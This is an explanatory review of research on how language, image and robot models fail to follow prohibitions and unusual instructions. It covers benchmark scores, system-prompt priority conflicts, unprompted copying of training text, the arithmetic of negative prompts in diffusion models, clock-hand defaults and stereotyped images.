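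The table gives English scores out of 100 for o3-high, the best model overall, and for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before it answers.

| Type of instruction | o3-high | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3-235B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 88 | 57 | 36 |
| Code without comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unconventional formatting | 68 | 58 | 22 |
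| Deliberately incorrect answers | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Instructional induction | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Mid-turn instruction changes | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| Overall | 76 | 54 | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps because it lets a model plan its answer and check a draft against the instruction. The overall scores fit this conclusion, and the gain in formatting is large. However, the reasoning version of Qwen did much worse at correcting faulty questions and slightly worse at leaving out comments. Turning on reasoning may therefore help with one habit but not another.

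To compare these results with ordinary instruction following, the study ranked 15 models on both its own questions and IFEval, an earlier benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Some models held the same rank on both, including o3-high, which came first. Qwen3-235B without reasoning fell from fifth on IFEval to 13th on the study's questions according to its chart, or 15th according to its text. Kimi-K2 fell from eighth to 12th. Good results on ordinary instructions are therefore weak evidence that a model will obey an unusual one. The ranks don't show how much accuracy any model lost, since a model can also fall several places when others do better.

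The benchmark is less informative about causes. It has no neutral condition, so a score of 68 for formatting could mean that the instruction removed most of a strong habit or that the habit was weak to begin with. It also does not compare models trained with and without the conventions. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures to fine-tuning data, but a model may also fail because the task is difficult.

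Some failures may be intended, since a developer that trains a model to be truthful might accept a low score when the model is asked for deliberately wrong answers. But on these questions in English, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94 and its GPT-4.1 scored 31, so a company-wide policy probably doesn't explain GPT-4.1's low score. Zhang and colleagues compare their instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test, which measure an ability without resembling daily life, and don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice.

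### Rules for writing code

Programmers have more practical reasons to forbid a model's usual approach. For example, a company may ban a software library for security reasons. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. The study labelled two of the six counter-intuitive because they required the model to avoid its likely approach. In 247 completed runs, the code satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones.

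The average gap of 9.3 points mainly reflects frequent failures on two rules rather than occasional failures on many. Those two rules, both about styling web pages, accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. The code broke one in 17 of 21 runs and the other in 19 of 21, mostly by placing styling instructions inside the page's code where the rules required a separate system called CSS Modules. Elsewhere, models broke only about 2% of the counter-intuitive rules.

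Even those two results need caution, because one of the tasks required CSS Modules, which need a second file, and also required all the code to be in one file. The study attributes five failures to this conflict, but every run of the task contained both rules, so the conflict may have contributed to other failures too. A user who gives incompatible instructions is partly responsible for the result.

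A follow-up tested one model, Claude Opus, on eight other bans, with nine runs for each. The model broke the ban on urllib, a Python library for working with web addresses, in all nine runs and never broke the other seven. It didn't use urllib to fetch pages, which the rule was meant to prevent, but it used another part of the library to split addresses into pieces. The model may have interpreted the ban too narrowly, and a more specific instruction might correct this.

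The study tested its rules as short tags, compact phrases and full sentences. In the main test, compliance with the counter-intuitive rules was 91.5%, 89.5% and 90.5% respectively, so the form made no detectable difference. As with the forbidden words in Rana's study, failures might be most common where the models were most likely to use the banned approach without a ban. The present study can't confirm this because it did not measure how often the models used each approach when it was allowed.

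Detector errors can greatly distort a persistence rate. The first automatic check reported 73 failures, but corrections to the scoring program reduced the number to 47, so more than a third of the original failures were false alarms. Some occurred because the program found a banned name in a comment, where it had no effect on the code. The review also covered 30 runs or checks marked as passes, too few to rule out missed violations. Asking a model to check the code was no substitute, because when it disagreed with the program, it was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times.

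### Preferences that override the order of instructions

A user's prohibition can also fail because it contradicts another instruction. The deployer's system prompt normally takes priority over the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models followed this priority.

One study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as answering in English versus French, or using versus avoiding certain keywords. It tested each rule in the system prompt with the opposite rule in the user's message. The models followed a single rule in 75% to 91% of cases when nothing contradicted it. When the rules conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of cases, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts.

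The study also placed both rules in the user's message, with no indication of which mattered more, to measure each model's own preference:

constraint bias = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of answers that obey each rule. If a model obeys the English rule in 60% of answers and the French rule in 20%, the bias is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Zero means the model obeys both rules equally often, and 1 or −1 means it only ever obeys one of them. Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5 in absolute value, so the models obeyed one rule more than three times as often as the other.

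All six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals, and to write longer answers rather than shorter ones when the limit was a number of sentences. They also tended to avoid keywords when one rule required them and another forbade them. One of the keywords was "awesome", which a model may seldom use unless asked, and this would make the rule against it easy to follow. Other tendencies differed between models. For example, Qwen-7B tended to write answers under 50 words, while Llama-8B tended to write answers over 300.

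These preferences make it harder to tell whose instruction produced an output. If a deployer asks for long answers, a user asks for short ones and the model writes a long one, it may have followed the deployer or its own preference. Swapping the two instructions would help to show which. If the answer is still long, the model's preference is the better explanation.

Geng and colleagues also attributed the rules to people, such as a chief executive and an intern, and concluded that social authority influences models more than the system prompt does. Each rule had the higher rank equally often, so a model that ignored rank would follow the higher-ranked rule about half the time. Qwen-7B followed it in 54% of cases with the executive and the intern, which is close to half. Its rate with the system prompt was 14%, which is much further from half and reflects a strong tendency to follow the user's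 message. GPT-4o-mini fits the conclusion better, at 70% for the executive and 48% for the system prompt. All six models are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so these rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

### Copying training text without being asked

Models can also repeat passages from their training text when the user has asked for something original, not for an existing text such as the lyrics of a particular song. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots ordinary writing tasks and searched online for text that matched their output. They counted text as reproduced if it was part of an exact match of at least 50 characters.

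Up to 15% of a model's text met this definition, and some answers consisted entirely of matching text. Text that people wrote about the same subjects had far less overlap. A match of 50 characters is only about eight or nine English words, so it can be a stock phrase that many people have written independently. The comparison with human writers helps account for this because they use stock phrases too.

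Instructions that discouraged copying reduced the average overlap with existing text but did not reliably prevent the worst cases. A lower average could leave the main problem in place, because one answer that copies a whole page may matter more to a copyright holder than a thousand that share a phrase with some website. Users will also find copying harder to notice than an unwanted bullet point or mention of a goblin, because they have to know the original text or search for it.

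## How negative prompts work in image models and why they fail

Someone who wants a picture without an elephant can write "no elephant" in the main prompt or, in some image tools, type "elephant" into the negative prompt, a second text box for listing what the picture should not contain. The two methods fail for different reasons. The first relies on the model to interpret the word "no", while in the second the software subtracts the effect of whatever is in the box.

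### Why "no elephant" can produce an elephant

Before an image model generates an image, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Many image models, including early versions of the open model Stable Diffusion, use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions.

Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh report in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2026) that explicit negation occurs in about 0.4% of the captions in COCO, 1.63% in CC3M, 2.5% in CC12M and 0.6% in LAION-400M, four datasets that researchers use to train or test image models. An encoder can therefore match almost every caption to its picture while ignoring the word "no".

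*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested how well CLIP models handle negation. In one test, the model had to choose which of four descriptions, such as "This image includes A but not B", matched a picture. Random guessing would score 25%. On COCO pictures, OpenAI's CLIP scored 16.3%, and NegCLIP, a version with extra training in how words combine, scored 10.2%.

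Scores below chance point to a systematic error. If a picture shows a dog, the false caption "This image does not include a dog" names something in the picture, while the true caption "This image does not include a cat" names something absent from it. A model that matches nouns and ignores "not" will pick the false one. Alhamoud and colleagues tested models from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and the larger ones did not reliably do better.

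CLIP's embeddings show the same problem, as captions of the form "X" and "not X" had overlapping embeddings. In one example from *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) measured a similarity of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, between "a dog running" and "a dog not running", and 0.87 between "a dog" and "a dog running". Adding "not" changed the embedding less than adding "running" did.

Text encoders can keep affirmative and negated captions apart, as one trained only on text did when Alhamoud and colleagues tested it for comparison. CLIP's training data seems to be a large part of the problem. Retraining NegCLIP on ordinary captions raised its score only from 10.2% to 10.6%. Training it on captions and multiple-choice questions with negations raised the score to 51.0%, though it still got about half the answers wrong.

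A better encoder does not guarantee a better picture, though. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to handle negation. The share of pictures that met every requirement in their benchmark rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, and this small gain may have another cause, because the two versions ran with different settings. The part of the model that draws the picture also has to respond to the difference between "red" and "not red", which its training did little to teach.

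### The arithmetic of a negative prompt

Most image models in these studies use diffusion to generate pictures. During training, developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often over 20 steps or more.

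Pictures match the prompt more closely if the software exaggerates the prompt's effect, a technique called guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the predictions is the effect of the prompt, and the software multiplies it by a number *w*, the guidance scale:

*ε̂* = *ε*(empty) + *w*[*ε*(pos) − *ε*(empty)]

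Here *ε*(pos) is the noise predicted with the main prompt, and *ε̂* is the noise that the software actually removes. Users later discovered that they could put a description of unwanted content in place of the empty prompt:

*ε̂* = *ε*(neg) + *w*[*ε*(pos) − *ε*(neg)]

Each step now moves the picture away from what the negative prompt describes. Collecting the terms makes the subtraction visible:

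*ε̂* = *w* *ε*(pos) − (*w* − 1) *ε*(neg)

In a simplified example, a single number measures how much one patch of a noisy picture looks like an elephant, and that number is currently 1. The main prompt is "the savanna at dusk" and the negative prompt is "elephant". With the main prompt, the model predicts that 0.4 of the elephant pattern is noise. With the negative prompt, it predicts that only 0.2 is noise, because the prompt describes an elephant. The formula gives *ε̂* = 0.2 + *w* × 0.2, and subtracting this from 1 gives what remains of the elephant.

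| Guidance scale *w* | Noise removed | Elephant pattern left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

At *w* = 1, the factor *w* − 1 is zero, so the result is the same whether the negative prompt is "elephant", "giraffe" or empty.

Many fast image models run at *w* = 1. Their developers train them to finish a picture in one to eight steps and usually switch guidance off, which also halves the work because the model makes one prediction per step instead of two. A negative prompt then has no effect unless the software applies it in some other way. Turning guidance back on damages the picture. Guo and Du asked a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a capybara in a Canadian winter, with "snow" as the negative prompt and *w* = 2.8. The picture had garish colours and blended the two prompts unnaturally.

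### Timing, overlap and excessive strength

Negative prompts can also fail when guidance is on. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines when they take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per picture. It tracks which parts of the picture the model associated with each word. When the main prompt asked for a woman with glasses, the model linked "glasses" to her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, the link formed only at the eighth step.

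The delay arises because the model makes its two predictions separately. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so the model can't place the glasses until her face has begun to appear. If the model links the negative prompt to the object too late, the object is already there. In one example, the model located a potted plant between steps four and seven, and the negative prompt removed it. In another, the model didn't locate the unwanted object until step eight, and the subtraction changed only small details.

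A negative prompt applied too early can also add the object it was meant to remove. Ban and colleagues found cases in which a picture had no glasses without a negative prompt, but gained them when "glasses" was in the negative prompt for only the first three steps. They argue that subtracting a glasses-shaped pattern from a blank area leaves a glasses-shaped mark, which later steps develop into glasses. They recommend applying the negative prompt only in the middle of the process. Their timing measurements come from ten pairs of prompts on one model, so the exact steps probably differ for other prompts and models.

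Another common cause of failure is overlap between wanted and unwanted content. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh et al., 2026) contrasts a room without bread, which models draw easily, with a bakery without bread, which they often draw full of loaves. The word "bakery" leads models to draw bread even if the prompt never mentions it.

Users can create an overlap themselves by naming the unwanted object in both the main prompt and the negative prompt. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows Stable Diffusion 3 pictures for a prompt that describes a cake and adds that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere". Elephants appeared even though the negative prompt was "A pink elephant". These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens, but the formula suggests a reason. If the main prompt also shifts the model's prediction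 towards an elephant, *ε*(pos) moves closer to *ε*(neg). In the savanna example, suppose *ε*(pos) fell from 0.4 to 0.25. At *w* = 4, the software would remove only 0.4 instead of 1.0, and 0.6 of the elephant would remain. It is therefore better to leave the unwanted object out of the main prompt when using a negative prompt.

Raising *w* to 16 would remove the elephant again, but it would also exaggerate every other difference between the two predictions, including colour and contrast. The last row of the table shows a similar problem on a small scale, because a value of −0.6 means less than no elephant, which corresponds to nothing in the training pictures. In actual generated images, such values produce harsh colours and distorted shapes. A strength high enough to remove an object completely may therefore damage the rest of the picture.

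### Value sign flip

Guo and Du's method, value sign flip (VSF), makes negative prompts work in fast models by moving the subtraction into the model's attention mechanism, which lets each patch of the picture take in information from the words of the prompt. Each patch has a query, and each word has a key and a value. The better a patch's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the patch takes in.

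VSF puts the words of the main and negative prompts into the same attention calculation, then reverses the sign of the negative words' values and multiplies them by a strength, *α*. It leaves the keys unchanged, so a patch that looks like an umbrella still matches the word "umbrella", but the match now subtracts the word's value from the patch instead of adding it. Guo and Du compare this to noise-cancelling headphones, which play an inverted copy of a sound.

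If *W* is the share of a patch's attention that goes to the main prompt, and *Z*⁺ and *Z*⁻ are what the patch would absorb from each prompt alone, the result is

*Z* = *W* *Z*⁺ − *α*(1 − *W*) *Z*⁻

When *α* = 3, the method subtracts 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 times *Z*⁻ in a patch of empty sky where "umbrella" receives 5% of the attention. In a patch just above somebody's head, where an umbrella is forming, the word might receive 40% of the attention, so the method subtracts 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times *Z*⁻. The correction is eight times stronger where the umbrella would be, whereas ordinary guidance uses one scale for the whole picture.

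In newer image models, the words of the prompt also exchange information with each other, so reversed values would distort the main prompt. VSF therefore keeps one unreversed copy of the negative prompt, which updates as the picture develops, and a second copy with reversed values, which affects only the picture.

To test the method, Guo and Du created NegGenBench, a set of 200 pairs of prompts in which the unwanted item is usually an essential part of the wanted one, such as the wheels of a bicycle. They used a language model that can process images to check whether the main object was present and the unwanted part absent, and to rate image quality from 0 to 1. The table compares VSF at two strengths with two earlier methods for fast models, NAG and NASA, and with ordinary guidance on a slower model.

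| Method | Main object present | Unwanted part absent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100% | 30.0% | 0.956 |
| NAG, adjusted for stronger removal | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, quality setting | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, strong setting | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |

The first row serves as a neutral condition, although some of the main prompts hint at the missing part with words such as "empty". The unwanted part appeared in 80.5% of pictures without a negative prompt and in 45.5% with the strong setting of VSF, which gives a suppression of 35 percentage points and a persistence ratio of 0.57. The share of pictures that no longer showed the main object rose from 1% to 13%, perhaps because some objects are hard to recognise without the removed part, such as a bicycle without wheels.

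The judge tended to overrate quality, but a small check by people also ranked VSF first at removing the unwanted part. Over 20 pictures per method, they found the part absent in 55% for VSF's quality setting, 25% for the adjusted NAG and 15% for NASA, which reversed the judge's order for the last two. VSF can also fail in new ways. A poster by Anish Pravin Kulkarni, *Generative Image Models do NOT "Know" how to interpret "No"*, shows a wall clock drawn with "minute hand" as the negative prompt. NAG left the minute hand in place, and VSF drew several hands.

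### Automated negative prompting

VSF changes what a negative prompt does, but somebody still has to write one. *Guiding What Not to Generate* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes them automatically, called Negative Prompting for Image Correction (NPC). It aims to get requested content right by suppressing whatever interferes with it.

The main example is a request for a green fire hydrant, a black elephant and a brown television, for which the image model drew a yellow hydrant. NPC first has a language model check the picture against the prompt. If the picture is wrong, the checker gives a reason, which in this case is the yellow hydrant. A second language model describes everything in the picture, including details that nobody requested, such as the television's vintage style. A third combines the reason and the description into several short candidates for a negative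 prompt. Some target the error ("yellow fire hydrant"), while others target incidental details ("vintage television").

Drawing a picture for every candidate would be slow, so NPC ranks them using the text encoder alone. Let *e*ₚ be the embedding of the main prompt, *e*ₙ that of a candidate, and *v*ₜ that of a key word *t* in the main prompt. The score is the average similarity between *e*ₚ − *e*ₙ and *v*ₜ over all the key words. A high score means subtracting the candidate should leave the important parts of the request intact. NPC then draws pictures with the candidates in order of score and stops at the first picture the checker accepts. If none passes, it returns the picture the checker rated highest.

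Park, Kim and colleagues conclude that suppressing distractions frees the model's attention for the rest of the request, which is how banning a vintage television could help to turn a hydrant green. In their measurements, the key words of the main prompt received 6.9% of the model's attention without a negative prompt, 9.6% with the targeted one and 7.5% with the incidental one, though these figures come from a single prompt.

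On GenEval++, which tests prompts that combine colours, numbers, sizes and positions, NPC got 57.1% of pictures right. The best competing model, Bagel, scored 37.1%, and FLUX.1-dev, from the model family NPC used for its pictures, scored 31.4%. On Imagine-Bench, which asks for surreal changes to familiar objects, NPC's lead was negligible, at 6.80 points against 6.78 for the next best model.

Some of the gain on GenEval++ may come from making several attempts and using a checker to choose between them, just as much of the participants' apparent skill in Vafa and colleagues' study came from blind rewriting. The benchmarks test whether requested content appears, so they don't show how well NPC would enforce a user's own prohibition. NPC relies on ordinary guidance, so it has no effect on a model that runs at *w* = 1.

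### Results for newer image models

Many newer image models use a language model to process the prompt, or are themselves extensions of one. Some of them handle "no elephant" better than CLIP-based models do, perhaps because language models have seen far more negation than CLIP has. The results vary widely, though.

On NegGenBench, GPT-4o left out the unwanted part in 70.5% of its pictures, and Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) did so in 49.8%. Alibaba's Qwen-Image left it out in only 19.0% with a negative prompt and 10.0% with the negation written in the main prompt. Qwen-Image also uses a language model to process prompts, so using one isn't enough to solve the problem.

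Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven open models, including Qwen-Image, on 4,800 prompts. They compared requests such as "a red cup" with "a non-red cup". Both required a cup, so a model could not pass by leaving it out. Qwen-Image satisfied 67.5% of prompts with a single positive statement and 35.2% of those with a single negated one. Across all the models, the rate for colours fell from 85.0% to 31.3% with negation, but it hardly changed for objects placed near or far from each other.

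The benchmark has no neutral prompts, as Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge, but the result for colours is still informative. A model that ignored "non-red" would presumably draw many cups in other colours and pass by chance. A pass rate of 31.3% suggests that the models responded to "red" and missed the "non-". If so, forbidding a colour by name makes it more common than not mentioning it, much as the word "elephant" probably caused an elephant to appear in the living room. The evidence for this effect is stronger here than it was for forbidden words in text.

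All eight models that Elfatairy and colleagues tried as judges agreed less with people when the question contained a negation. If the prompt was for a cup that is not red, evaluators should therefore ask the judge model whether the cup is red and count "no" as a pass.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest benchmark, with more than 900,000 pictures from six models. It pairs prompts that ask for something with prompts that rule it out, and three automated detectors score how clearly that thing appears. The sensitivity score is the average for prompts that ask for the thing minus the average for prompts that rule it out, so a perfect model would score 1 and a model that ignored negation would score 0. The table lists these scores alongside those from the other two benchmarks.

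| Model | Unwanted part absent (Guo and Du) | One positive statement, then one negated (Elfatairy and colleagues) | Sensitivity (Gautam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 49.8% | Not tested | 0.090 |
| Qwen-Image | 10.0% to 19.0% | 67.5%, then 35.2% | 0.024 (2512 version) |
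| FLUX.2-klein-9B | Not tested | 72.8%, then 29.0% | 0.039 |
| Midjourney v7 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.027 |

The sensitivity scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often any of them fails. The detectors often gave similar scores to pictures with and without the object, which pushes every result towards zero. Their classifications of individual pairs of pictures also differed from people's. The gap between models is more reliable. On the same 1,200 prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the average of three open models. Midjourney's score comes from only 228 prompts, all with explicit negative words such as "no", which were the hardest kind for the open models.

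Human judgements give a better idea of the failure rate. People saw the forbidden content in 87.3% of the pictures that FLUX.2 and the 2512 version of Qwen-Image generated for negated prompts. Gautam and colleagues did not collect human judgements for the OpenAI and Google models.

Wording matters for the newer models too. Gautam and colleagues found that all three open models were more sensitive to an ordinary word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "not clean", than to "no" or "not". Park, Singh and colleagues found that FLUX.1 scored 0.85 on prompts with "missing", 0.76 with "no" and 0.25 with "without", though the prompts also differed in content. Both results support describing the wanted scene directly, for instance as "bare shelves" instead of "no bread".

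Broader benchmarks can hide the problem. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups negation with pronouns and consistency in a grammar category, so a model could score well in that category and still handle negation badly.

The older findings therefore apply to some current models more than others. The arithmetic of guidance holds for any model that uses it. The tests of CLIP explain failures in models that depend on CLIP, but cannot by themselves explain those of Qwen-Image. The strongest commercial models fail less often than the open models, but GPT-4o still drew the unwanted part in nearly 30% of NegGenBench pictures. None of these benchmarks covers ChatGPT Images 2.5, whose rate may be lower.

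### Training a robot to follow negated instructions

Robots show a similar failure, which one study largely removed through training. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 92.77% of simulated tasks with ordinary instructions but only 2.60% with negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A robot picking up food at random would do better, so the model was apparently going for the object named in the instruction. It plainly had the skills to do the tasks, but the negated instructions did not get it to use the right one.

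Li and colleagues paired each negated instruction with ordinary instructions that would satisfy it, such as placing the hamburger on the plate. They froze the original model and inserted small layers, which learned to recognise a negated instruction and make its internal representation resemble that of one of its paired instructions. The training also made the model represent the camera image similarly to how it does when the instruction asks for the hamburger. This required no new recordings of robots following negated instructions.

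Success on negated instructions rose from 2.60% to 88.45%, while success on ordinary ones stayed almost the same, at 92.51%. On a physical robot arm, it rose from 12.4% to 88.8% across five household tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Two other models improved less, reaching 57.75% and 63.30%. Conventional training on recordings of negated tasks worked about as well for π0.5, at 88.60%, but took about 180 hours instead of 4.6.

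Success on negated instructions fell to 21.35% without the step that adjusted the representation of the camera image, so changing how the model represented the words was not enough. This may also be why a better text encoder helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 so little. When a separate language model rewrote each negated instruction as a positive one, success reached only 55.70%, although that model was small and a stronger one might do better.

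The study shows that training can remove most of this failure in at least one narrow setting. Li and colleagues trained the robots for a known set of negated instructions and a limited range of tasks, whereas an image model would have to handle any object a user might forbid.

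## Objects, styles and stereotypes that image models keep adding

Describing the wanted picture in positive terms avoids the problems with "no" and "not", but it doesn't always work. A user who asks for a clock showing 2:35 may still get one showing ten past ten, the usual time in watch advertisements. The common explanation is that almost all the training pictures of a subject share some trait, so the model draws the subject with that trait whatever the prompt says.

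### What prompts and internal steering can reach

This explanation is hard to check on a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what is in its training data. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) therefore trained small image models on pictures they made themselves. Each picture showed two coloured shapes, one partly covering the other, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The full set had 54 combinations of shapes and colours, with 1,000 pictures of each.

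The researchers tried to get a target picture either by describing it in the prompt or by steering the model, which meant adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it generated the picture. They derived those numbers from pictures of the target and left the model's weights unchanged. Small classifiers then checked the shapes and colours. Reachability in this study means the share of pictures that match the target, whereas *GenCtrl* counts a value as reachable if any sampled input produces it.

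With balanced data, prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time, and so did steering applied to the encoded prompt. The researchers then added three obstacles to the data, one at a time.

| Obstacle | Change to the training data | Prompts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Fewer pictures have a feature, such as a square in front | Success falls slowly until about 1% of pictures have the feature, then sharply, and reaches zero when none do | The sharp fall is smaller, and steering can still put a square in front more than half the time when no training picture has one there |
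| Incomplete captions | Captions leave out a feature, such as the colour of the back shape | The model does little better than chance on that feature | Better than prompts, but below 30% on average when captions mention fewer than two of the four features |
| Tied features | The back shape is blue whenever it is a circle, and never otherwise | The model fails to separate blue from circles | Moderate success |

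Rodriguez and colleagues call the sudden change near 1% a phase transition. A few more examples made a large difference below that level but little above it. The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to commercial models, which learn thousands of kinds of object, most of them surely rarer than that.

The experiment distinguishes pictures that a model cannot produce from pictures that it can produce but users cannot get by prompting. If steering produces a blue square at the back and the matching prompt does not, the model can draw the square even though users still cannot get it by asking. The developer can then no longer say that the model lacks the ability.

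The steering numbers come from pictures of the target, so they may supply some of the missing knowledge. However, steering the encoded prompt uses only about 5,000 of them, compared with 3.7 million weights, so most of the drawing must still come from the model.

Models trained on photographs of faces showed similar patterns, with gender and hats as the features. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering improved pictures of a beaker, a person walking left and a rainbow in shades of grey. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often steering helps.

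### Clocks that show ten past ten

Clocks make a convenient test of a visual default because the position of the hands is either right or wrong. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models on a commercial platform in October 2026. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks. One version mentioned no time. The others gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, described the position of each hand in words, or combined that description with a drawing of the three clock faces.

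Two AI models read the clocks without being given the prompt or the name of the model that drew each one. Their readings matched on 96% of the clock faces, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the requested time and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. The table covers the 20 current models, though two of them could not accept the drawing.

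| Prompt | Pictures with all three clocks correct | Individual clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Not applicable | 74% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 25% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 22% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 5% |

The first row gives the base rate. Cazzaniga tested a request for 2:35 rather than a prohibition such as "not 10:10", but the request rules out 10:10 just as firmly. Treating the requested digits as a prohibition gives a suppression of 49 percentage points and a persistence ratio of 0.34. The request also doesn't mention 10:10, so naming the forbidden time can't have caused the remaining cases.

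The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows six of them, with nine pictures per prompt.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was requested | Correct pictures with digits | With words | With words and a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
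| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt can override even a strong default. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it got every picture right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 had only a weak tendency to draw 10:10, but it never drew all three requested times from text alone.

MAI Image 2.5 resembles the small models that needed steering. It set every clock to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or described the hands, but it got all nine pictures right when given the drawing. The model can evidently draw other times, and an ordinary user can get them by attaching a picture. Krea 2 failed even with the drawing, so it may be unable to draw the times, but the failure doesn't prove that.

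In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time written on the clock, for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The request had clearly reached the model, but the model did not turn it into hand positions. The drawing may have helped partly by making the clocks simpler, because some models copied its flat style as well as its angles.

Two OpenAI models, GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst, have largely solved the problem. Each drew all the requested times in all 27 of its pictures with digits, including those from a repeat of the test on a second platform. But the test used only three times of day, and even if the pictures were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

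Older models did far worse. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on prompts for clocks showing 48 times in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within six degrees of the right position.

The researchers then trained one of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on about 10,400 clock pictures in which 10:10 was less common than average. When the prompt gave the time in ordinary text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When they converted the requested hand angles into special inputs and trained the model to use them, accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks. So more varied pictures were not enough without a better way to tell the model which angles to draw. Because the researchers trained the model further, this result doesn't show what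 the original model could do.

### Stereotypes under counter-prompts

Demographic traits are harder to measure than clock hands, because a generated person has no actual ethnicity or gender to check the detector's label against. The detector can only classify how the person looks.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues first measured defaults in Stable Diffusion by generating 100 pictures for each of several prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a software developer". A measure based on CLIP classified 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of real ones in the United States were white. Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, so the measure may share some of the model's associations.

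Bianchi and colleagues also tried counter-prompts, which ask for the opposite of the stereotype. "A white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, some of whom now had blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple or damaged house. Adding "from diverse cultures" gave more varied software developers and flight attendants but did not remove the stereotypical features from pictures of terrorists. The researchers judged these images by eye and reported no rates, so the results show that counter-prompts can fail but not how often.

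In one comparison, OpenAI's DALL·E was given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", and it drew a visibly disabled person who appeared to be listening to somebody else. It did show the woman leading when "disabled" was replaced with "blonde", so the model could draw a woman in charge of a meeting but failed when the prompt also made her disabled.

Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens met the same difficulty when they used Midjourney 5.1 to try to reverse the familiar picture of a white doctor treating African children. They published a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) describes prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". Midjourney could depict Black African doctors and white suffering children separately. When the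 prompts combined them, the children were almost always Black, and the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures.

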